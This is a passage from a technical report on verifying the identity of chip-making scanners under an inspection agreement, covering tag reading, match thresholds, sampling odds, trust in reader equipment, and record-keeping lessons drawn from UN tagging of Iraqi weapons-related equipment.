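| 5. The seals are intact and genuine | Accident, emergency repair, or a fault in an electronic seal | Undeclared opening, or a counterfeit seal |
| 6. The findings agree with the service log | Poor record-keeping | Undeclared work, or a false explanation for damage |

Inspectors should examine and photograph the surface before they dock the reader, so that nobody can later blame the reader for a scratch. The service log is the host's own account, so they should read it last, after writing down their findings, to keep it from influencing what they see.

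Inspectors also need to test the reader before using it. The later START reader came with a target for checking focus, magnification, alignment, brightness and lens cleanliness. They could also bring a spare tag from headquarters and read it at the start and end of each day. If the spare scores badly too, the problem is almost certainly the reader.

Electronic seals can also produce misleading results. BDM tested the VACOSS-S, a fibre-optic seal that the IAEA then used. One seal that had been through rain and salt fog passed its check at the test laboratory, but had rusty connectors by the time it got back to BDM. When testers opened its loop once, it recorded several openings. An inspector who saw only the log might have accused an honest operator of opening the seal repeatedly. Some batteries also failed without a low-battery warning.

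### Telling the causes apart

If every tag in a plant scores lower than on the last visit, the cause is probably the reader. Comparing the average score between visits could reveal a drifting reader before any single tag fails. *The effectiveness of sampling plans based on both item-by-item tests* examines a similar idea for nuclear material, where a statistic for a whole group of items can reveal small falsifications that are hard to see in single items.

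If only one tag scores low, inspectors should look at where the mismatch is. BDM wrote a program that alternated between the reference image and the new image more than once a second, so that any changes appeared to blink. The program took about two minutes to set up, and BDM's staff found signs of tampering just as quickly by looking at the tag. They therefore used the program mainly to confirm what an inspector had seen and to train people.

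Hill and colleagues suggested extending the program to show a tag's whole history, which would be especially useful on a scanner that inspectors visit for years. Wear from cleaning should build up gradually, whereas an alteration or damage from a dropped tool would appear between two visits. The service log may show whether anyone was working near the tag in that period.

If the whole pattern is wrong, two readers agree and the surface looks clean, the tag is probably not the original. Inspectors should then ask the plant to stop the machine so they can check the fingerprints on its internal parts. If the fingerprints are wrong too, the host has probably substituted the machine. If they match, the machine is genuine but someone has replaced its tag. A technician may have broken the original tag and tried to hide the accident. But the original could also be on another machine, so inspectors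 should look for it.

A good match isn't proof either, because a tag keeps its original pattern when it is transferred. Inspectors should also compare the metal around the tag with the baseline photographs and examine the edge of the resin. Padilla and Valencia, in *Arms Control Verification Technologies*, argue that passing several independent tests gives more confidence than passing one. The checks on a scanner are fairly independent, since a forger who copied the tag perfectly would still have to defeat the seals.

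### Setting the match threshold

Suppose an inspectorate has 25 scanners with four tags each, including the identifiers on seals, and reads all 100 tags twice a year. It would wrongly reject a tag about once every five years using BDM's higher threshold for the START reader (41.2), and once every 5,000 years using the lower one (20.6).

BDM chose 20.6, which met its requirement that both kinds of error be no more common than one in a million. But its false-acceptance figure covers only unrelated tags, whereas a forger can work from the original and keep improving a copy until it looks right.

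The million or so comparisons by Gonzales and colleagues have the same limitation. Even if no other tag matches the original, someone who has the original may still be able to copy it. Smartt and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot calculate a tag system's absolute security, because it depends partly on how hard the tag is to copy.

The inspectorate would have to commission copies to find out how well a copy can score. It could pay an independent laboratory to make the best copies it can, then score them on the readers that inspectors use. The threshold for accepting a tag should be above the best copy's score and below the scores of worn but genuine tags. If the two sets of scores overlap, no threshold will work, and the inspectorate needs a better tag or a reader that records more detail.

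If 30 copies all failed, the inspectorate could be 95% confident that fewer than about 10% of similar copies would pass, since 0.9³⁰ is about 0.04. It would still not know how often a better forger's copies would pass.

Until someone runs such a test, two thresholds would be safer than one:

- **41.2 or more:** the pattern passes.
- **From 20.6 up to 41.2:** inspectors read the tag again with a different reader and examine it under a microscope.
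- **Below 20.6:** the pattern does not match, and inspectors look for the cause.

By BDM's figures, a genuine tag would fall into the middle band about once in five years, so the extra work would be negligible. A copy that scored 30 would at least get a close examination. More genuine tags would probably fall into the middle band than this, because BDM's figures don't allow for years of wear and corrosion. The inspectorate should therefore record how its own tags score as they age and adjust both thresholds as those scores accumulate. It would also have to work out new thresholds for any reader that scores tags differently.

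The number of lamps under which a tag must match also matters. The START reader used a median, so a few bad pictures did little harm, but Gonzales and colleagues' design requires a match under every lamp. Suppose there are four lamps and a genuine tag has a 1% chance of failing under each, independently. If all four must match, the reader will reject a genuine tag 3.9% of the time (1 − 0.99⁴). If three are enough, the rate falls to 0.06%, but a forger has one less pattern to reproduce. A reasonable compromise is to allow a failed match under one lamp at first, then repeat the reading under that lamp until it gives a clear picture.

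### When the reader gives no answer

Some readings produce no score at all. In Merkle and colleagues' trials this happened 14% of the time. At that rate, an inspectorate reading 100 tags should expect about 14 failures on the first try, and usually between 7 and 21. If the second try fails at the same rate, and independently of the first, the number left is

100 × 0.14 × 0.14 ≈ 2.

A third try would usually clear those.

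However, the failures may well not be independent. Misread labels caused 73% of them in the trials, which would be about 10 of the 14. If the software misread those labels because they were scratched, it will probably misread them again, and about 10 tags will fail the second try instead of two. A faulty reader could fail on every tag.

Equipment in a bay could also make every reading attempt there fail if it emitted radio-frequency fields. In BDM's tests of its later reader, such fields shut down the portable power supply at many frequencies between 14 kilohertz and 321 megahertz. Inspectors should therefore change something before trying again, for example by using another reader or typing in the tag's number by hand.

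Inspectors should record these cases as "no reading", separately from mismatches. Padilla and Valencia describe a radiation detector for warheads, the Trusted Radiation Identification System, that makes this distinction by displaying only "yes", "no" or "failure". So that failed readings can't be excused indefinitely, if a machine gives no reading on two visits in a row, inspectors should confirm its identity by its fingerprints and then replace its label or tag.

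### How many tags to check

Inspectors who can't check every tag can check a random sample. The IAEA judges a sample by the chance that it contains at least one defective item, according to Krieger and Burr's *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*. Suppose 5 of 100 tags are bad and inspectors check 30. The easiest first step is to calculate the chance that they miss all five.

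The inspectors leave 70 tags unchecked, so the first bad tag is among them with a probability of 70/100. If it is, 69 of the other 99 tags are also unchecked, so the probability for the second bad tag is 69/99, and so on:

70/100 × 69/99 × 68/98 × 67/97 × 66/96 ≈ 0.16

The inspectors therefore have about an 84% chance of finding at least one bad tag. For a sample of n from N tags, of which d are bad, a good approximation is

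chance of finding at least one ≈ 1 − (1 − n/N)ᵈ

which gives 83% here. To reach 95%, inspectors would have to check 45 tags.

These calculations assume that the host cannot predict which tags the inspectors will choose, and that every bad tag fails when they read it. If the reader detected only half of the bad tags it checked, the chance of finding at least one would fall from 84% to about 56%. A larger sample can partly make up for a weak test, but even checking all 100 tags would raise that chance to only 97% (1 − 0.5⁵).

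Sampling suits the IAEA because its calculation assumes enough defects for a state to acquire a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, roughly the amount needed for a bomb. A state that took a little from each of many containers would leave many defects to find. But on a register of scanners, one false machine could matter. If one of 25 machines is false, an inspector who checks n of them has an n/25 chance of finding it.

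| Machines checked | Chance of finding the false one |
|---|---|
| 5 | 20% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 80% |
| 24 | 96% |
| 25 | 100% |

Inspectors would have to check 24 of the 25 machines to be 95% sure of finding the false one, so they might as well check all 25. If they instead checked five at random every six months, they would have only a 59% chance of finding it within two years (1 − 0.8⁴). Sampling would save little, because inspectors have to travel to each plant anyway and can read each extra tag quickly.

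Sampling makes more sense for checks that stop production, such as reading the fingerprints inside a scanner. If inspectors opened one randomly chosen scanner a year, they would have only a 4% chance of picking the false one. But the host couldn't be sure that any particular machine would stay closed, which might be enough to discourage a swap.

### Who has to trust the reader

The inspectorate worries that the host has altered the tag reader to accept a false tag, while the host worries that the reader contains a hidden sensor that collects information about the plant.

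*Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers* (Tolk, 2007) uses *authentication* for checking that equipment works as specified and that nobody has modified it to give false results. *Certification* is the host's check that the equipment does not reveal sensitive information. *An Architectural Approach to Authentication and Certification of Arms Control Equipment* (Benz and Tolk, 2018) traces research on both problems back about 30 years.

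For authentication, Tolk recommends buying components anonymously where possible, so that an adversary doesn't know which ones to alter. Inspectors can compare the hardware with a trusted copy by eye, by X-ray and under a microscope, and use cryptography to check that the software is unchanged. Testing the reader on known tags is necessary but not enough, because the reader could contain what Tolk calls a hidden switch, a feature that lets equipment pass its tests and then give false results in use.

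To certify a reader, the host would check for radio signals, sounds and unexpected signals on cables. In environmental tests, the monitor, reader head and computer of BDM's later reader all emitted more radio noise than the military standard allowed. The noise was presumably harmless, but a host might have trouble proving that it carried no information. A reader for a chip plant should be well shielded from the start.

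Each side would also like to be the last to examine the reader in private, which is impossible if there is only one. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, propose a way around this, using several identical copies:

1. The two sides design the equipment together and exclude any component that either side does not fully understand.
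2. The host certifies several copies.
3. The inspectors choose one copy at random for the inspection and at least one more to take home. The two sides store the rest under joint seal as spares.
4. The inspectorate examines its copy at home, in as much detail as it likes.
5. The two sides test the chosen copy together at the site, then use it.

A simple example shows why this works. Suppose the host certifies ten readers and secretly alters some of them. The inspectors choose one to use and two to take home, and their laboratory can detect any alteration. The host succeeds only if the reader in use is altered and both of the others are clean. Its best choice is to alter three, which gives a success rate of

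3/10 × 7/9 × 6/8 = 17.5%.

The laboratory then has a 53% chance of finding at least one altered reader. If the host altered only one, the host would succeed 10% of the time and the laboratory would catch the alteration 20% of the time. Few hosts would risk exposure at those odds, but the odds depend on the laboratory being able to find the change.

The host has to guard the copies after certifying them, and the inspectors have to keep control of the chosen reader until they use it. Otherwise either side could tamper with them. MacArthur and colleagues admit that random selection can become cumbersome and expensive, and that its practical details are not well understood. They also say that joint development had been only partly demonstrated.

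A tag reader is an easier case than the warhead detectors these procedures were meant for. A warhead measurement may be secret, so the equipment has to process it internally and show only a simple result. But a picture of a resin patch 15 millimetres across reveals almost nothing about a scanner, so both sides could keep a copy of every picture and compare them on their own computers. Neither would then have to rely on the reader's software for the verdict. They would still have to trust the camera, and the host would want to make sure only the agreed pictures left the plant.

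### Taking tags away for study

A laboratory can examine a tag more thoroughly than a field reader can, because it has more time, better microscopes and equipment for identifying the materials. Tolk points out that inspections become much simpler if inspectors may remove some tags or seals at random and analyse them at home, because the threat of this analysis would deter most cheating.

Seals are the best items to remove from a scanner, since inspectors replace them periodically anyway. Suppose 5 of 100 seals are counterfeit and good enough to pass in the field. If inspectors take 10 at random, the chance of getting at least one counterfeit is about 42%, and if they take 20, it is about 68%. They should choose the seals during the visit, so that the host has no time to prepare.

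Removing the main tag is more awkward, because the new one has to overlap with the old, as in planned work. A resin tag should also crumble as it comes off, so inspectors need to take all their pictures first. The laboratory could then compare the resin and flakes with a sample the inspectorate kept from the original batch. Removing one or two main tags a year would probably be enough, unless a visit raised doubts about a particular machine.

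### Reporting an unresolved case

Most mismatches would probably be false alarms. The inspectorate in the earlier example, which makes 200 readings a year with a threshold of 41.2, rejects a genuine tag about once in five years. If a host tried a false tag once in 20 years and the reader always caught it, there would be about four false alarms and one real case in that time, so only about one mismatch in five would come from cheating. The cheating rate is invented, but the inspectorate would have to expect far more cheating than this to treat a single mismatch as proof.

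The IAEA's sampling plans use a suitable word for this. If the difference between a declared value and a measured one exceeds a threshold, the result is an "alarm", and inspectors then investigate the cause. A tag inspectorate could give each machine one of four results:

- **Confirmed:** every check passed, or inspectors found a satisfactory explanation for any that didn't.
- **No reading:** the equipment gave no answer after repeated attempts.
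- **Unresolved:** at least one check failed and inspectors don't yet know why.
- **Identity contradicted:** several independent checks, including the fingerprints, show that the machine is not the registered one.

Even the last result should describe only the machine. The parties should decide whether the host has broken the agreement, since there could be an explanation that inspectors don't know about. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 made a similar separation by creating a Special Verification Commission, which met at either party's request to settle compliance questions.

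A report on an unresolved case should state only what the inspectors observed. It might say: "The tag on scanner 14 scored 18 with one reader and 19 with another. Both readers passed their checks before and after. The surface has a scratch 4 millimetres long, and the service log records no work nearby. The outer seals are intact." The host should be able to add its own explanation, and both sides should sign the pictures even if they disagree about what the pictures mean.

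The report should also say what happens next and by when. For scanner 14, the host could agree to leave the machine where it is and stop it within 30 days for a fingerprint check. Until then, the scanner would stay on the register and count towards the host's limit, but its identity would be marked as unconfirmed. The plant could keep using it, because stopping production over a scratch would punish hosts for accidents and encourage them to hide future damage.

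If the fingerprints match, inspectors fit a new tag and close the case, even if they never find out what caused the scratch. If the host refuses the check or keeps postponing it, the report should record that separately. The inspectorate should also look at unresolved cases together. If it expects one false alarm in five years, the chance of three in a single year is about 0.1%. It should first rule out a shared cause, such as a new cleaning fluid, but three cases at one plant would justify opening every scanner there.

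## Keeping the register: what happened to tagged equipment in Iraq

Inspectors compare a tag with a record, so a mistake in the record can make an honest host's machine look fake. The closest precedent for keeping such records on factory machines comes from Iraq. After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council created the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) to eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, while the IAEA dealt with nuclear work. UNSCOM also had to make sure Iraq didn't rebuild these weapons with civilian equipment, such as vaccine fermenters that can also grow anthrax. It couldn't destroy every such machine, so it set out to list them and track each one.

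### How UNSCOM built its inventory

Iraq did not accept long-term monitoring until November 1993. UNSCOM then began baseline inspections, which the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the Status of the Implementation* (1994) describes. Teams decided whether each site needed monitoring and gathered the information for a site protocol, a file listing what was there and what later inspectors should check. By October 1994 UNSCOM had written or planned about 155 protocols, roughly 30 for missile sites, 50 for chemical sites and 75 for biological ones. Iraq had to update its own declarations every six months.

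One team tagged 330 pieces of biological equipment at about 31 sites in 11 days. The inspectors described and photographed each piece, and the details went into a database for later teams. Other teams tagged nearly 200 missile-related items and more than 1,300 short-range missiles that Iraq could lawfully keep. The missile tags also worked as seals, because inspectors placed them where modifying the missile to extend its range would disturb them. UNSCOM planned to recheck up to 10% of these missiles up to three times a year. If it selected them at random each time, any one missile would have had at most a 27% chance of being checked in a given year (1 − 0.9³).

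Besides tags, the system included more than 50 cameras at missile plants, which showed what was happening around important machines, and resident experts in Baghdad, who visited the sites. The missile teams would rotate, with the first due to leave after about two months. The tags let newcomers match each machine to its entry in the register.

Iraq was supposed to give 30 days' notice before moving or modifying any of the biological equipment, but by October UNSCOM had received no notices. Inspectors had also found some tags damaged or missing within about four months of the main round of tagging. UNSCOM sent a team to find out why, but there seems to be no public explanation.

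The inventory was also incomplete. Iraq declared 35 biological sites in January 1994, but by October UNSCOM was planning protocols for more than twice as many. Some equipment never reached the inventory because Iraq was hiding it. According to the United Nations' *Letter Dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives* (1999), which forwarded two UNSCOM reports, Iraq removed 197 pieces of glass equipment from its main chemical weapons plant before inspectors arrived in 1991, then moved them around Baghdad in shipping containers until 1996.

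### What the tags were made of

UNSCOM called the tags on missile equipment "tamper-proof" and specially designed, but there seems to be no public description of their material or of any device for reading them. A United Nations photo caption from 1995 describes an inspector checking a tag on a Silkworm missile for signs that someone had tampered with the missile or removed parts. A later American list includes tag numbers for biological equipment, such as B000194, and refers to a tag as a "label".

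This suggests numbered labels that inspectors read by eye, perhaps with some feature that showed tampering. If so, they were more like tamper tape than a reflective particle tag, and the loss of these labels is weak evidence about how long a particle tag's resin would last. Iraq's experience is better evidence about record-keeping, which depends much less on the kind of tag.

### When inspectors returned

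Inspections stopped in December 1998 and resumed on 27 November 2002 under UNSCOM's successor, the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). According to the *Twelfth Quarterly Report of the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission* (2003), UNMOVIC staff carried out more than 550 inspections at about 350 sites in three months. They established a new baseline at every site that inspectors had visited before 1998. They identified the function and contents of each building, checked equipment that already had tags, and applied new tags and seals from a supply of about 35,000.

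UNMOVIC does not appear to have published a count of the old tags that survived those four years. Such a count would be the best available evidence of how well tags last on working factory equipment.

There is better evidence that monitoring as a whole worked. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* reports that Iraq halted its concealed missile projects once monitoring was fully running, and resumed banned missile work only between 1999 and 2002, when inspectors were away. But cameras, visits and import controls operated alongside the tags, so nobody can say how much the tags contributed.

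### What the figure of 7,900 counts

The invasion of March 2003 ended the inspections, and UNMOVIC had to follow the sites by satellite. UNMOVIC's *Twenty-first quarterly report on the activities of the United Nations Monitoring, Verification* (2005) identifies 109 sites that looters or others had stripped to some degree. Of these, 52 had lost all their monitored equipment and materials, 44 had lost part, and 13 had lost things stored in the open. UNMOVIC knew from Iraq's declarations and its own inspections that about 7,900 monitored items had been at the 109 sites. This figure is not a count of lost tags, because some of the items may have remained and UNMOVIC did not report how many had tags.

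It did estimate how much of Iraq's recorded equipment had gone:

| Equipment | Removed | Recorded in Iraq | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosafety cabinets and glove boxes | 14 | 259 | 5% |
| Spray, freeze and drum driers | 12 | 190 | 6% |
| Fermenters and similar tanks | 37 | 405 | 9% |
| Chemical reactor vessels | 53 | 98 | 54% |
| Machines for making missile hardware | 289 | 340 | 85% |

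The differences probably have little to do with tags. Only 12 of the 109 sites were biological, and UNMOVIC thought local guards had protected the biological sites better. Satellite images also could not show what was inside undamaged buildings or where the missing equipment had gone. Some of it left Iraq as scrap. The broadcaster RFE/RL reported that scrap shipments had included engines from banned missiles, and that UNMOVIC had suggested Iraq make a new inventory.

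### The 56 tags at Tuwaitha

The Iraq Survey Group, the US-led team that searched for banned weapons after the invasion, checked some of the tagged equipment on site. Its 2004 report includes an annex, *Summary of Known UN-Tagged Equipment*, that lists 56 items. All are types used in biological work and seem to come from Tuwaitha, a nuclear research centre near Baghdad.

| Result | Items |
|---|---|
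| Located, with no move recorded | 11 |
| Located in another place | 2 |
| Located in another place and damaged | 2 |
| Not found | 41 |

The team therefore located 15 of the 56 items. According to a note at the end of the list, "not found" means only that nobody positively identified the item. This "may have been due to the removal of the label", or the equipment might have been absent, destroyed or somewhere else. The figure of 41 items not found therefore doesn't show how many machines or tags were lost.

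The team located all seven items listed in or just outside building 53, which housed a chemical pilot plant and a workshop. It found none of the eight in building 18, and none of the nine in a building for biological pesticides. War, looting or clearance probably emptied some buildings and spared others. If labels had peeled off with age, the losses would likely have been more evenly spread. Most of the items in building 53 were also large steel vessels, which are harder to carry away than laboratory equipment.

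Missing labels may still explain some cases. The team failed to find nine of the ten freeze dryers on the list, yet UNMOVIC's satellite survey counted only 12 dryers of any kind removed nationwide. Either people took many dryers from buildings that looked intact from above, or some were still there without their labels.

The records also had faults that the war did not cause. Remarks on 15 of the 56 entries, or missing details in them, point to a problem:

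- Nine double-jacketed vessels have no description beyond those words, because their entries were still "awaiting tag sheet".
- Inspectors tagged one incubator by mistake, after an earlier team had reported it as a shaker incubator.
- A freeze dryer has a tag number even though an earlier team had judged it impossible to tag.
- Another incubator has a tag number, but the remark beside it describes it as untagged.
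- One biosafety cabinet was neither declared by Iraq nor listed by an earlier team, and another has no known room.
- Someone had written 101 over the correct model number, 141, of a shaker.

The team located none of these 15 items. That may be a coincidence, since nine of them were in one building, but nobody could have matched an unlabelled steel vessel to an entry that read only "vessel". The UN's database presumably held more detail than the published summary.

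The list may contain other errors that nobody marked. The team recorded a powder dispenser from building 39 as being in building 59, but the remark beside it describes an instrument for measuring particles. That sounds like the particle sizer in the row above, which belonged in building 59 and which the team recorded as not found. The team may have found the sizer and recorded it under the wrong tag. The tag numbers also run from B001501 to B001514 but skip B001509. That tag may have been on a machine elsewhere, but the list includes no explanation for the gap.

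Some tags covered several pieces of equipment. One covered a fermenter control unit with five components, and another covered three fermenters and their controls. If someone had separated the parts, the tag would have stayed with only one of them.

### What to record for a chipmaking tool

Looters could not carry off an immersion scanner the way they could a freeze dryer, and 25 scanners need far fewer records than the thousands of items in Iraq. But clerical errors, moved equipment and long breaks in inspection could happen under any agreement.

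The Tuwaitha list identifies each item by its tag number, so an entry is hard to continue if the tag is lost. A register of scanners should instead give each machine a permanent entry number. Each tag and seal, like each registered part, should have its own record with the dates it was attached to the machine and removed.

Inspectors should finish the record before they leave the plant. One inspector could fill in the sheet while another checks it against the machine, which might have prevented the mistaken tag on the incubator. Headquarters should account for every tag number it issues, including spoiled and unused tags. Anyone correcting an error should keep the original entry and write the correction beside it, with a date, a reason and a name.

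The register also needs to separate the state of the machine from the state of its tag, which "not found" did not do.

| What inspectors find | Machine | Tag |
|---|---|---|
| The tag and the other checks pass | Confirmed | Present |
| The tag is gone, but a second identifier matches and inspectors can explain the loss | Confirmed | Missing |
| The tag is gone and inspectors have not yet checked another identifier | Unresolved | Missing |
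| The bay is empty | Not seen | Not seen |
| The host refuses entry | Not checked | Not checked |

The second row depends on work done at the baseline inspection. Suppose a main tag has a 2% chance of going missing between half-yearly visits. With 25 scanners, inspectors would find one missing each year on average (25 × 2 × 0.02). A surface fingerprint near the main tag would usually let them identify the scanner without opening it, provided the two are far enough apart that one accident is unlikely to destroy both.

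Photographs are a cheaper backup. The baseline set should show the whole machine, its serial plate, the tag with the surrounding metal, nearby welds and every seal. UNSCOM also measured and photographed the main parts of each type of missile so that later teams could recognise modifications. An inspectorate could make a similar reference file for each model of scanner.

The entry should also describe what the machine can do. Tucker (1996), in *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment*, explains how knowing this helped at Al Hakam, a plant that Iraq said made a bacterial pesticide. Its spray drier could produce particles too fine to settle on crops but suitable for a weapon that people would inhale. Documents later confirmed that Iraq had meant the plant to make biological weapons. For a scanner, the useful figures would be its wavelength, numerical aperture, wafers per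 hour and how accurately it aligns one layer with another.

Tucker, a former UNSCOM inspector, also shows the value of checking a host's figures against its suppliers' records. Western companies' sales records showed that Iraq had imported nearly 39 tons of material for growing bacteria in 1988, but UNSCOM could account for only 22. An inspectorate for chipmaking tools could likewise compare the number of registered scanners with purchases of lenses, lasers and imported components. Surplus parts might be spares, but they could also point to an undeclared machine.

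If inspections stop for a few years, as they did in Iraq, the register should keep every entry open and show when inspectors last verified it. When inspectors return, they should carry out a new baseline inspection and compare it with the old one. It would help if the host country had a permanent office for this work. Iraq set up a directorate in 1993 to deal with the inspectors, and *Strengthening Biosecurity in Iraq* describes how it became the basis of the country's present monitoring authority.

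Detailed records could worry an honest host. Iraq complained that UNSCOM was gathering intelligence that others might use for hostile purposes. A list showing exactly where every advanced scanner is would help a government plan an air strike. The register should therefore leave out process settings and customers' names, and only staff who need the exact locations should have access to them. The host should review photographs before they leave the plant, but inspectors should refuse any cropping that hides an identifying feature.

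Both sides should hold a copy of the agreed record. After each update, the inspectorate could compute a digest of the file (a short string that changes if anyone alters the file), and both sides could sign the digest. Neither could then rewrite an old entry without the other noticing.

### A sample entry

This entry continues the earlier example of scanner number 14, up to the replacement of its lens. All the details are invented.

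| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Machine | 14, immersion scanner; maker, model and plate number as in photographs 1–3 |
| Location | Plant 3, bay 12, since 14 March 2028 |
| Current result | Confirmed, 8 September 2032 |
| Performance | 210 wafers an hour at baseline; 240 since new stages and laser in June 2030 |
| Base frame F1 | Main tag R-058; metal fingerprint P-020, 15 centimetres from the tag |
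| Measurement frame M1 | Fingerprint P-021, last matched 18 May 2032 |
| Projection lens L2 | Fingerprint P-066, fitted 18 May 2032; replaced L1, now in sealed crate C-09 at plant 3 |
| Seals | S-204, lens to measurement frame; S-205, base frame to structural cover; both fitted 18 May 2032 |
| Old tag | R-031, applied 14 March 2028; six readings from 81 down to 76; found broken off 9 September 2031 |
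| Action on old tag | P-020 matched; inspectors recovered the fragments, which a laboratory matched to the original batch; R-058 applied 9 September 2031 |
| Service history | Stages and laser, June 2030; lens, May 2032; inspectors attended both |
| Photographs | 1–46, with date, camera and position for each |
| Corrections | Bay first entered as 21; corrected to 12 on 15 March 2028 after checking photograph 4 |
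| Open questions | None |
| Signatures | Two inspectors and the plant's representative, for each change |

An inspector who had never visited plant 3 could use this entry to confirm the scanner's identity even if R-058 had fallen off the day before. The inspector could also see that L1 still exists and go to check its crate. For 25 scanners, one person at headquarters could compare every entry with its photographs and signed visit reports each year. That person should not have taken part in the visits, since people tend to overlook their own mistakes.
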